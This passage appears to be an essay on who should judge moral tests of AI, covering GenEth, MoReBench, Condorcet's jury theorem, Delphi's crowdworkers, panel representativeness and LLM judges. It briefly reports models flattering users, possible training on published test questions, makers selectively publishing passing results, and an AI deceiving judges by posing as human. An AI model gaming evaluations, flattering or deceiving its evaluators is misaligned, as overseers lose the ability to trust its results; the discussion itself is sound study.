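To evaluate the rules, Anderson and Anderson put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered assisted driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched GenEth's.

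One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions. Without that ethicist, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent, which is still high.

But 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used to train GenEth. Its rules reproduce all their training verdicts by design, so on these questions the test measured whether the outside ethicists agreed with the people who had supplied the verdicts. Only the remaining 11 questions tested whether GenEth could extend its rules to new cases, and the overall figure combines both kinds of question.

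Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question. They take this as evidence of a consensus, but their totals suggest weaker agreement. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. Since the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists must have split two against two on six of the 28 questions, where the project's ethicist provided the deciding vote.

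They think they could improve the score by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant ethical features more directly. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also encourage the ethicists to see each dilemma in the system's terms. An ethicist who thinks those terms leave something out would then have less chance to show it.

### No decisions where ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson write that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expect this to leave plenty for machines to do, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

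The rule is appealing because it keeps machines out of the cases where an ethicist's verdict is least reliable. How much it restricts them depends on what counts as genuine disagreement. If one dissenting ethicist counts as disagreement, GenEth could act in only 17 of the 28 test dilemmas. If a three-to-two majority counts as consensus, as Anderson and Anderson's reading of their results implies, it could act in all 28.

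An artificial agent also can't always stay out of a dispute. When a car must either take control or leave the driver alone, declining to decide leaves the driver in control, which is one of the disputed options. A chatbot can do better by telling the nurse that ethicists disagree and explaining why. In the GenEth test, the question about the patient who refuses treatment caused the most disagreement, and Anderson and Anderson thought a machine was unlikely to be given that job. People now bring dilemmas like this to chatbots, so a test that left them out would miss some of the advice that matters most.

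### Are philosophers harder to sway?

If studying ethics improves moral judgement, irrelevant details should influence ethicists less than other people. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas influenced philosophers as much as it influenced other people. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate this effect in a study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields.

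All participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to divert it towards one person with a switch, and the other was to stop it by pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor. Among all participants who read about the switch and the push, 24 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when the push came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among ethics professors, the share who rated the acts equally rose from 26 per cent with the switch first to 56 per cent with it second. It rose less among other philosophers, from 42 to 52 per cent, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

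The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, although the outcomes were the same. Of the philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

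The researchers told half the participants to consider other ways of describing the case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the scenarios, who said they had stable opinions about them, or who claimed expertise on exactly these issues. In 2012, the order of the cases had also changed which general moral principles philosophers went on to endorse, but that result did not reappear in 2015.

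*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a broader, preregistered experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople responded to five scenarios, each designed to provoke a different bias. In one, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five who will be saved or the one who will be killed. Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference was not significant.

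Only one effect was clearly significant among the philosophers. Their judgments differed depending on whether outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found. In the shark scenario, only the laypeople were significantly affected. Horvath and Wiegmann regard this as a real advantage for the experts, although Wiegmann conceded, when Schwitzgebel questioned him, that the result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. They also found no sign that people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, a bias that earlier studies had reported in philosophers. The evidence against the philosophers is therefore mixed, but it gives little support to the idea that their first reactions are much steadier than other people's.

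An organiser can largely cancel out order effects by varying the order from judge to judge. Wording is harder to control because the machine generates its own. An ethicist might accept a plan if one chatbot writes "200 people will live" but reject the same plan if another writes "600 people will die".

Singer's expert has ample time, so these experiments do not refute him. Even the participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect took a median of 98 seconds over their first boxcar case. The experiments do undermine the practice of recruiting experts and then using them like any other online raters, as the Wharton study did. If experts are valuable because they work carefully, a panel that hurries them gets very little benefit from their expertise.

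### Experts who write the mark scheme

In a newer kind of test, specialists have more time and write down in advance what good reasoning about a dilemma should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind with 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI must decide how to act, for example whether to bend the reporting rules so that scarce medicine reaches sick children.

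Each dilemma comes with a rubric that lists at least 20 things an answer should do or avoid. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total. The expert who wrote each rubric gave every criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Nearly two in five criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. The rest cover clear reasoning, sensible trade-offs, practical help and the avoidance of harmful or illegal advice. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could edit it, and then the research team checked it.

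This avoids much of the disagreement about conclusions. Two ethicists who differ over whether the nurse should report her colleague can agree that a good answer considers the patients, the colleague's addiction and the nurse's own position. To see whether the rubrics favoured one side, the researchers had experts write essays for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. Strong essays scored 0.53 on average for one conclusion and 0.55 for the other, a difference easily explained by chance. The scores also differed between essays that the experts had written to be poor, middling or good.

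A perfect score would be 1, so even the good essays missed much of what other experts had put on their lists. One reason may be that the essays were about 500 words long, and answers that mention more points score higher on a checklist. *MoReBench* reports the same problem with machines. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, apparently because it wrote out more of its reasoning. A second version of the score corrects for this by penalising length.

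The researchers ran the benchmark on 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They scored the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers. On average, the reasoning met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 48 per cent of those for weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, for example, omitted the risk that young chess players who depend on an AI tutor would think less independently and so do worse in their next tournament. A model's scores in mathematics, coding or general popularity did not predict its score on the benchmark.

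The researchers used an LLM judge (a large language model that scores other models' output), rather than the experts, to mark which criteria each of these answers met. They had compared several candidates with human experts on 7,176 decisions and chose gpt-oss-120b, which was nearly as accurate as the best candidate and cost about $2 for the trial instead of $156.

When two experts independently checked whether answers met the criteria, they agreed well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were agreeing on whether an answer mentions the patients, for example, which doesn't establish that it should. The second expert's review of the criteria comes closer to testing that, though approving a colleague's list is easier than writing the same list independently, and people tend to accept a sensible draft. A better test would have two groups of experts write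 rubrics for the same dilemmas without seeing each other's, and then compare the resulting rankings of the models. Adding a third group of careful laypeople would show whether writing the rubrics requires ethicists.

The weights are moral opinions too. An expert who gives +3 to respecting the patient's wishes and +1 to the family's distress has judged that the patient's wishes matter more, even if the rubric doesn't include a verdict on what the patient should do. The 53 experts who made these choices came from ten countries, with 83 per cent from the United States, Britain and Canada, and 74 per cent were men.

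### Philosophers, clergy or clinicians?

About a third of the *MoReBench* experts had no doctorate but had professional experience related to moral philosophy, and the Wharton study's experts included clergy. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that nobody can be a moral expert, or advise others as one, without knowing moral theory. By this stricter standard, a pastor who gives wise advice but has never studied moral theory does not qualify.

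In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and care less about their education and training than they do for other kinds of expert. Laypeople also suggested professional judges as moral experts. Professional judges, however, neither claimed the qualities that laypeople expected of a moral expert nor believed strongly that moral expertise exists.

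If judges should be chosen for their character, ethicists have no clear advantage. Pierson mentioned to McGrath that ethicists are more likely than other people to say that one should give to charity, but don't give more. McGrath compared them to doctors who smoke, whose medical knowledge nobody doubts. The comparison works fairly well for a panel that reads a chatbot's answers, because a selfish ethicist can still notice a bad argument. It works less well for a panel looking for cruelty or condescension, which a decent person with no training may notice sooner.

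Clinical ethicists advise hospital staff on difficult cases. Matheson, McElreath and Nobis (2018), in *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement*, start from this practice when they ask what it would take to be a moral expert. Part of the answer may be knowledge that isn't moral. McGrath gives the example of a history professor who tells students which Nazi was the worst. The students can reasonably accept this moral claim because the professor knows what each Nazi did. A clinical ethicist likewise knows whether a nurse who steals painkillers usually gets treatment or loses her licence, and what happens to patients whose doses go missing. Others can check this knowledge, so McGrath's objection doesn't apply to it. But it is narrow, and the same ethicist may know nothing useful about driverless cars.

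Clergy have checkable knowledge too. A rabbi can say whether a chatbot has explained Jewish law correctly, and other rabbis can look up the sources. Philosophers can do the same for ethical theories. For a smaller set of 150 examples in *MoReBench*, experts wrote rubrics that each followed one of five theories, and models had to reason within that theory. The models met about 65 per cent of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and 57 to 58 per cent for Aristotle's virtue ethics and for a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. To mark such answers, experts need to agree on what each theory implies, but not on which theory is true. The nurse, however, did not ask for a Kantian answer. If the chatbot gives her a good one, the experts can confirm that it applied Kant's theory correctly, but they will still disagree about whether the advice was right.

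## Should the judges be a sample of the public, and of which public?

If ethicists are split over whether the nurse should report her colleague, an organiser could ask a thousand ordinary people instead. There are two arguments for doing this. The first is that a thousand ordinary people might be right more often than five experts, even if each person is a worse judge than an expert. The second is that a standard the public has to live with should come from the public, whether or not the public is any good at ethics. Someone who accepts the second argument doesn't need the first, but many people find the first attractive because a mathematical theorem supports it.

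### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each judge has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows, with its chance approaching certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

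Take three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which adds 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, a little more often than one judge alone. Larger panels gain much more:

| Number of judges | Majority right, if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each judge is right 40% of the time |
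|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If five ethicists are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 laypeople who are each right only 60 per cent of the time would be right far more often. But when each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An organiser who doesn't know whether her judges are right more than half the time can't tell whether a bigger panel will help.

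The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer for the judges to find, so it is no use to someone who thinks an answer is correct because the panel chose it.

### A thousand judges who count as twenty

The condition that judges err independently is hard to meet. A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes will still be correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts. Members of the same social group share many of these. If a thousand judges all grew up hearing that decent people never inform on a workmate, and this is bad guidance for the nurse, they will tend to get her case wrong together.

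A standard formula shows how much this costs. If n judges have a correlation of r between any two of them, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. When r is 0, the formula gives n. When r is 1, the judges are always right or wrong together, and it gives 1. With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.05, it gives 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. A hundred such judges already count as 17, and no number of them can count as more than 20.

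Even a small correlation between judges' errors can make a large panel much less reliable. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 1,000 independent judges is almost never wrong. With a correlation of 0.05, the majority would be right about 82 per cent of the time, assuming the effect of shared influences follows a bell curve across questions. The five ethicists would do slightly better if their errors were independent. Two members of the same group would have a correlation of 0.05 if group membership explained 5 per cent of the differences between judges, which is about what Saakyan and colleagues found for demographic characteristics and strictness. This is only a rough guide, because strictness isn't the same as being wrong.

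This gives the organiser a reason, unrelated to fairness, to recruit from many groups. If she takes 100 judges from each of ten groups, and the groups' errors are unrelated, the panel counts as about 168 independent judges instead of 20. In practice it would count as fewer, because people in different groups live in the same period and often share influences such as television.

Correlation can make a large panel worse than a single judge. Suppose the judges' upbringing helps them on half of the questions, where each is right 80 per cent of the time, and misleads them on the other half, where each is right 40 per cent of the time. A single judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A panel of a thousand will get almost all of the first half right and almost all of the second half wrong, so it will be right only about 50 per cent of the time.

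The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version of Condorcet's result, in which larger panels are more reliable than smaller ones but not infallible. It assumes that questions on which judges do better than chance by a given amount are at least as common as questions on which they do worse by the same amount. That assumption seems reasonable for questions in general, but people who design moral tests often choose dilemmas because they are hard, and shared influences may mislead people most on those questions.

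### Delphi and its 137 workers

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used a crowd as the moral standard for Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Delphi rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

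The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The figures don't show whether the crowdworkers were right. Many other tests have the same limit. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

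About 87 per cent of the 1.7 million judgments derive from a single dataset, Social Chemistry, which 137 workers helped to create. It contains 292,000 rules of thumb, or about 2,100 per worker. One is that it's rude to run a blender at 5am. The Delphi team made more examples from these rules by rewording them, reversing them and adding context. The Wharton study had the same problem of repeated choices, but on a much smaller scale.

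Of the 137 workers, 89 per cent were white, 7 per cent were Black and 94 per cent had lived in the United States for at least ten years. In another of the datasets, 98.5 per cent of the workers were in the United States. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi represents a limited part of the population, "educated, white crowdworkers in the US".

The first version of the Delphi paper described the judgments as diverse. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that this could mean that the workers held different moral views, that they came from different backgrounds, or that the examples covered many topics. They found some support for the last interpretation but no evidence for the other two. The Delphi paper gave no indication that anyone had asked the workers about their moral attitudes.

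Talat and colleagues also object to treating a crowd's opinion as a moral standard. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because moral questions, unlike questions about an ox's weight, have no answer that anyone can verify. They point out that hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and that a model trained on the judgments of people there could learn it.

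In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answered several of these criticisms. They say Delphi describes what people believe and does not tell anyone what to do, much as the World Values Survey reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them. They take no side on whether moral questions have objective answers. If such answers exist, averaging many judgments might get closer to them, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar. Even if none exist, the average describes a shared morality.

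The comparison with the World Values Survey would be more convincing if Delphi's answers looked like survey results. A survey reports what share of people in a country disapprove of something, but a Delphi answer such as "it's rude" doesn't indicate whose view it is. The project added a disclaimer to its website, but only after visitors had got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal pronouncements, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*.

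The comparison with marbles partly answers the objection about the ox, because Condorcet's theorem needs a correct answer to exist, even if nobody can look it up. But we know that crowds are good at guessing the number of marbles in a jar because someone can count them, and we have no such evidence about crowds and morality.

The Delphi team tested whether the model would grant 38 human rights to 213 kinds of people, and found what look like shared errors. The model failed to grant the right in 1.3 per cent of cases overall, but in 6.1 per cent of cases about socio-economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. The wording may explain part of this, because "poor people have the right to own property" can also be read as a claim about how things are. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the rates fell to 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. Most of the remaining errors concerned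 a few groups, such as homeless people and people from North Korea.

Some of Delphi's mistakes came from its poor handling of numbers, which a more representative group of workers would not have fixed. The Carnegie Council article notes that Delphi rated spending $15,000 or even $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as "okay", and suggests that less privileged families may see a bias towards the rich. But Delphi also rated practising the drums as acceptable at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm, which is unlikely to be anybody's moral opinion.

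### Blurry faces and unfamiliar faces

A defender of the crowd might say that ordinary people judge clear moral cases, such as torturing a cat, very reliably, so we should trust them, or a system that learns from them, about harder ones. Schuster and Kilov take this argument seriously because something similar works for face recognition. Workers can't reliably identify people in blurry photographs, but they can label clear photographs of the same people, and a system that learns from the clear photographs can then identify the blurry ones, sometimes better than any human.

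They give two reasons why this doesn't carry over to controversial moral questions. Face recognition works on blurry photographs only if the system has learned from enough correctly labelled photographs of the same person. If the workers know Barack Obama but not the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, the system may recognise Obama in a blurry picture but not Rudd in a clear one. A controversial moral question might be like the blurry picture of Obama, where what people already know is enough to find the answer, or like the picture of Rudd, where most people lack the relevant knowledge and the system learns their mistakes.

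Researchers can find out which it is for faces by testing the system on photographs of people whose identity they know, but controversial moral questions raise McGrath's problem that ethics has no independent check. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth, where most people wrongly believe that one should endanger the old to protect the young. More judgments from this society would only reinforce the error. They argue that someone who reasonably thinks favouring the young is wrong has no reason to defer to a crowd that disagrees, though they don't assume that it is wrong.

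The same argument applies to a panel of human judges. An organiser could give the judges a qualifying test of clear cases and exclude anyone who fails it. That would remove careless or cruel people, but it wouldn't show that the remaining judges are right more than half the time about the nurse.

None of this shows that crowds are wrong about controversial questions, and the same doubt applies to ethicists. Crowds may also still help, because moral disagreements often involve questions of fact. If the judges disagree about the nurse because some of them think that no patients went without painkillers, a larger panel may well be better at noticing the line in her message where she reports that some did. The organiser can check the judges' answers by reading the message. The theorem is most useful for questions like this, where she can find out how reliable the judges are.

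### What "representative" leaves out

Even if a large crowd isn't necessarily accurate, an organiser may want her panel to reflect accurately what the public thinks, and for that it has to resemble the public. Researchers often call a sample representative when it has the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups as the population, but such a sample can still be skewed in other ways. Aharoni and colleagues matched their judges to US adults on these traits, but half the judges had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third of American adults.

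Religion and politics are at least as likely as age and sex to affect a moral verdict. A panel with the right number of 60-year-old women might have very few who go to church. Choosing people at random from the whole population would tend to balance all of these traits, including ones the organiser hasn't thought of. But many people refuse to take part in surveys, and those who agree may not be typical.

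Matching a panel to the population on each trait separately can also leave out people with certain combinations of traits. Suppose half of a population are women and half are graduates. A panel of 50 women with degrees and 50 men without degrees matches the population on both traits, but includes no women without degrees and no men with them. If women without degrees are the people most likely to object to a chatbot's advice about childcare, this panel will probably miss the objection.

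Talat and colleagues add that demographic traits are at best an imperfect proxy for moral views, which fits the finding that these traits explain little of why some judges are stricter than others. An organiser could ask potential judges about their moral views directly, for example whether loyalty to a friend can justify a lie, and choose a panel whose answers match the public's. She would need data on the public's answers, some of which could come from the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions since 1981. She would still have to decide which moral views to match, because a panel balanced on abortion might be unbalanced on loyalty.

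### Reweighting ten people

When a panel has the wrong demographic mix, the organiser can weight its answers to match the census, as Petrova and colleagues did. Of the 137 Social Chemistry workers, for example, 7 per cent, or about ten people, were Black, compared with about 13 per cent of the US population.

Suppose these workers judge a chatbot that told a woman to call the police about a stranger in a parked car outside her house. Three of the ten Black workers approve, and so do 89 of the other 127. The approval rate is 92 out of 137, or 67 per cent. To make the ten Black workers count for 13 per cent of the result, the organiser gives each of them a weight of about 1.8 and each of the others a weight of about 0.94. The weighted approval rate is 0.13 × 0.30 + 0.87 × 0.70 = 0.65, or 65 per cent.

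The new figure gives Black Americans their proper share of the result, but it still relies on ten people to represent them all. If one of the ten had answered differently, approval in the group would have been 20 or 40 per cent instead of 30. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 60 per cent. This uncertainty has little effect on the overall result, because the group makes up only 13 per cent of it, but it matters a great deal if the organiser wants to know whether most Black Americans approve of the advice.

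Reweighting becomes unworkable when a group is tiny on the panel but large in the population. Suppose a panel is meant to represent the whole world, but 98.5 per cent of its members are in the United States, as in one of Delphi's datasets. Only about 4 per cent of the world's people live there, so each judge from elsewhere would have to count about 1,600 times as much as each American. On a panel of 200, the three members from elsewhere would determine 96 per cent of the result. Jiang and colleagues say that future data should ideally come from a worldwide population. This would require recruiting new people.

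### A country, the users or humanity?

Someone has to decide whom a sample should represent before recruiting it. For a chatbot that people use worldwide, the obvious candidates are the people of a particular country, the chatbot's users and humanity as a whole.

On matters of custom, the people of the country where the user will follow the advice seem the best judges. Delphi called it normal to eat with one's left hand in India, where many people consider this unclean and offensive. A panel of Americans might miss the mistake, and so might a panel drawn from all humanity, since more than four-fifths of its members would live outside India.

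A panel representing all of humanity also has practical problems, because neither allotting judges by population nor giving each country the same number is neutral. If an organiser allotted 1,000 judges by population, about 180 would be Indian, 40 American and one Swedish. If each country had the same number, a person in Iceland would have thousands of times as much influence as a person in India.

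Jiang and colleagues note that researchers can reach different accounts of morality by collecting judgments from one country, from speakers of one language or from the whole world. They leave the choice between universal standards and local beliefs to "collective social decisions". It seems right for a research team to defer that choice, but it still has to be settled which population decides. If Americans decide that American standards should apply everywhere, people in India may reasonably ask why they had no say.

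Local judges are a much worse choice when the local majority is prejudiced. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to turn away a Roma family without giving the real reason, and the chatbot helps him. In a country where most people are hostile to Roma, a representative national panel might approve. Its verdict would accurately reflect public opinion, but anyone who thinks such discrimination is wrong would consider it a bad moral judgment. Judges from elsewhere may be less likely to share this prejudice, although they will have prejudices of their own.

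An organiser could show the same conversation to separate panels in several countries and publish each panel's verdict. If the panels agree, the organiser doesn't have to choose between them, although they could all be making the same mistake. If they disagree, readers can see that no one country's opinion represents the world's.

One advantage of a panel of users is that they know what the chatbot is like and rely on its advice. But the mix of users depends on who has internet access, who can pay and which languages the chatbot handles well, so it can change when the company lowers its price. Heavy users would also dominate the panel if the organiser sampled conversations instead of people. In the landlord's case, he is a user, but the family he turns away may never have used the chatbot.

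## Should affected people, the makers or other AI systems have a seat?

The Roma family has to live with the result of the chatbot's advice to the landlord, but even a sample of the whole population would include very few people like them. It seems strange to judge how a machine treats people without asking the ones it treats badly.

### People with the most to lose

Under the affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Villagers appeal to this idea when they demand a vote on a new airport nearby. The decision after a moral test is usually whether to use the machine, so under this principle anyone the machine's conduct would affect should have a say, including people who never use it.

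Affected people may be better judges of some things. A Roma woman who has often heard that a flat has "just gone" may see through the chatbot's polite excuse, while someone who has never had trouble renting might think it tactful. However well they judge, people who could lose their homes because of a machine also have a claim to help decide whether anyone should use it.

A population sample gives everybody the same chance of a seat, although some people have much more at stake. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents are Roma. A random panel of 100 would have one Roma member on average. If seats followed stakes, and each Roma resident had 50 times as much at stake as anybody else, the Roma share of the seats would be

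(1,000 × 50) / (1,000 × 50 + 99,000 × 1) ≈ 0.34

or 34 seats out of 100. The figure of 50 is invented, and choosing a realistic one would mean comparing the loss of a home with much smaller inconveniences. But even a figure of 10 would give them nine seats.

One problem with the principle is that it counts interests that don't deserve protection. The landlord has something at stake too, and slaveholders had much to lose from abolition. An organiser can refuse to count such interests, but she is then making a moral judgement before the panel meets. The principle is also not much help in choosing judges for a general-purpose chatbot, which affects almost everyone a little. It works better if the organiser tests one use at a time, such as advice to landlords.

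Affected people may also be partial. Rawls wanted judges with nothing to gain or lose, and a man who has just lost a flat because of a chatbot may condemn even its harmless answers. But people who have never faced discrimination aren't necessarily neutral, since some of them benefit from it.

Courts let victims testify but keep them off the jury. An organiser could do the same with affected people, and that may be enough if she wants them only for what they know. But a panel can ignore testimony, so anyone who thinks affected people have a right to a say will want them to have votes.

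### Who speaks for a toddler or a hen?

Some of those affected by a machine can't judge it, so somebody has to speak for them. Examples are two-year-olds who play with a talking toy, and hens whose farmer gets advice from a chatbot on housing them more cheaply.

Children and hens can't dismiss a bad representative, so it seems wise to appoint several with different interests. Parents know their own child best, but a parent who gets an hour's peace from the toy has her own reason to favour it. A child psychologist has less to gain and has seen many more children, but has never met this one. A vet can recognise a hen in pain, though one who works for egg producers may not want to upset them. A campaigner against farming has no financial stake in eggs, but might object to any advice that helps a farmer. It also seems wise to ask each representative for evidence from what the child or the animal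 does, such as sleeping badly or avoiding part of the barn.

Deciding how many seats these representatives should have is much harder. A farm may have one farmer and 50,000 hens, so allocating seats by number would leave the farmer with almost no influence. The organiser has to decide how much a hen's interests count compared with a person's, which is one of the questions people disagree about most.

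Experts also stand in for people who could speak for themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a code for chatbots' social behaviour that forbids flattery, claiming to have human feelings and other habits that encourage dependence. One of the cases behind it is a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. The researchers drew on users' reports, but they consulted psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, who deal with harm on online platforms, and gave users no vote on the code.

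### A community instead of an interrogator

People can also become affected by a machine during a test, if they have to live with it for a while before judging it. Pantsar proposes something like this in his community-based intelligence test, which replaces the single interrogator with an online community. An AI joins as any new member would, and nobody tells the others that it is a machine. It works and talks with them, perhaps for a couple of years, before they learn that they have been judges.

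In Pantsar's test, the members of a community judge an AI that has joined them. His main example is a community of mathematicians, in which the AI would write papers and discuss proofs. If human newcomers joined at the same time, the members try to pick out the AI. If the AI joined alone, they could rate the intelligence of several members, including the AI, and it passes if they don't rate it below the others. Pantsar would not just ask them whether the newcomer is a computer, because people in such tests tend to mistake humans for computers. He has no plans to run the test.

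The version with ratings would be easier to adapt to morality, because members could say whether the newcomer treated people worse than other members did. They would judge its conduct over a long period as well as its opinions. This matters because a chatbot may behave well at first and badly later. Huang and colleagues found that models broke their code more often in longer conversations than in replies to a single message, but the researchers had chosen those longer conversations because ChatGPT first misbehaved in them after its opening reply.

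Several other things would have to change:

- **Secrecy.** A machine that poses as a human for two years is deceiving its judges, which is an odd thing for a moral test to require. Pantsar notes that an AI not trained to deceive would admit what it was if somebody asked, so an honest machine could end the test at any moment. The organiser would have to tell members about the machine and accept that some will mark it down for being one.
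- **Opportunities.** Members need to see the machine keep a secret, share credit or own up to a mistake. A forum about proofs may provide few such occasions.
- **Outsiders.** Pantsar expects communities to weed out incompetent members, since it is in their own interest. But a community can profit from cruelty to people outside it. A landlords' forum might be delighted with a member who is good at turning away Roma families, so the judges must include people whom the community affects.

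Judges who have known an agent for a long time can also be swayed by its flattery. When Huang and colleagues tested 26 models, replies broke the rule against flattery in 54 per cent of the checks for it. Two years of compliments might win over a community that would not be swayed during a brief test.

### What makers know, and what they want

A machine's makers know what they trained it on, which behaviour they rewarded, what hidden instructions it follows and how it did in unpublished tests, while outsiders have to guess. For example, Huang and colleagues published their test questions in May 2026, and two models released that September, xAI's Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, broke the code least often. An outsider would wonder whether the companies had trained the models on those questions. The researchers checked with 229 conversations they had kept private, and the same two models did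 best again. The companies could have found out from their own records.

But the makers want the machine to pass. They can influence the result by writing the standard, choosing the raters or grading the answers themselves, as GenEth's own ethicist did when GenEth was tested.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a maker's standard as the test. Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic, and the study mainly tested the company's Claude models against a standard adapted from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow. Single models and teams of models wrote business proposals, such as a plan to make a bank's loans more profitable. The result was unflattering for Anthropic, since teams of Claude Opus 4.1 produced much less ethical proposals than the same model did alone.

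GPT-4.1, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, scored low both alone and in teams. Shen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because OpenAI did not train GPT-4.1 on Claude's constitution. They built a second standard from OpenAI's published rules, but they didn't know whether OpenAI trains its models to follow them. They also say they measured whether the models kept to a developer's standard, not whether they were ethical in any broader sense, a distinction that a company might leave out of its advertising.

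A maker can influence the verdict as much by choosing the raters as by writing the standard. Suppose a chatbot has a 30 per cent chance of passing with any one rater pool, and the maker tries five pools whose results are independent. The chance that at least one pool passes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If the maker publishes only a passing result, the test will mislead readers even if every judge was honest.

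Makers can share what they know without having a vote. They can give the panel their training records and answer its questions, while somebody else chooses the judges and commits to publishing the judges' verdict, whatever it is. But makers may leave out information that makes the machine look bad, and outsiders often can't tell.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives the answer it has to mark and written instructions, for example to choose the better of two answers, score an answer, or decide whether it meets a particular criterion. A program then reads the verdict from the model's reply. The judge that Shen and colleagues used considers eight areas, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy, and scores each proposal from 1 to 7. They ran it on seven models from different companies and averaged the scores.

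The main attraction of using a model as a judge is the volume of work it can do. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 26 models for 3,147 possible violations each, a total of 81,822 verdicts. A person spending one minute on each would need about 34 forty-hour weeks. The ranking of the 26 models hardly changed when they replaced Claude with a judge from OpenAI or Google.

Human panels may also include answers written with language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which up to 45 per cent of submissions to an online survey were written this way. An organiser who pays for a thousand online judges may get several hundred LLM verdicts without knowing which models produced them.

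Kilov and colleagues nevertheless object to using LLM judges to test whether a model notices the morally relevant features of a situation. We could trust such a judge only if we knew that it noticed these features itself, which is the ability being tested. They compare it to "having the students mark each other's homework". Human judges face a similar problem, as McGrath's doubts about ethicists showed, but people have a claim to a say in how machines treat them. An AI system would have such a claim only if it had interests of its own, which is disputed, so the usual case for LLM judges depends entirely on how well they judge.

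### The people behind an LLM judge

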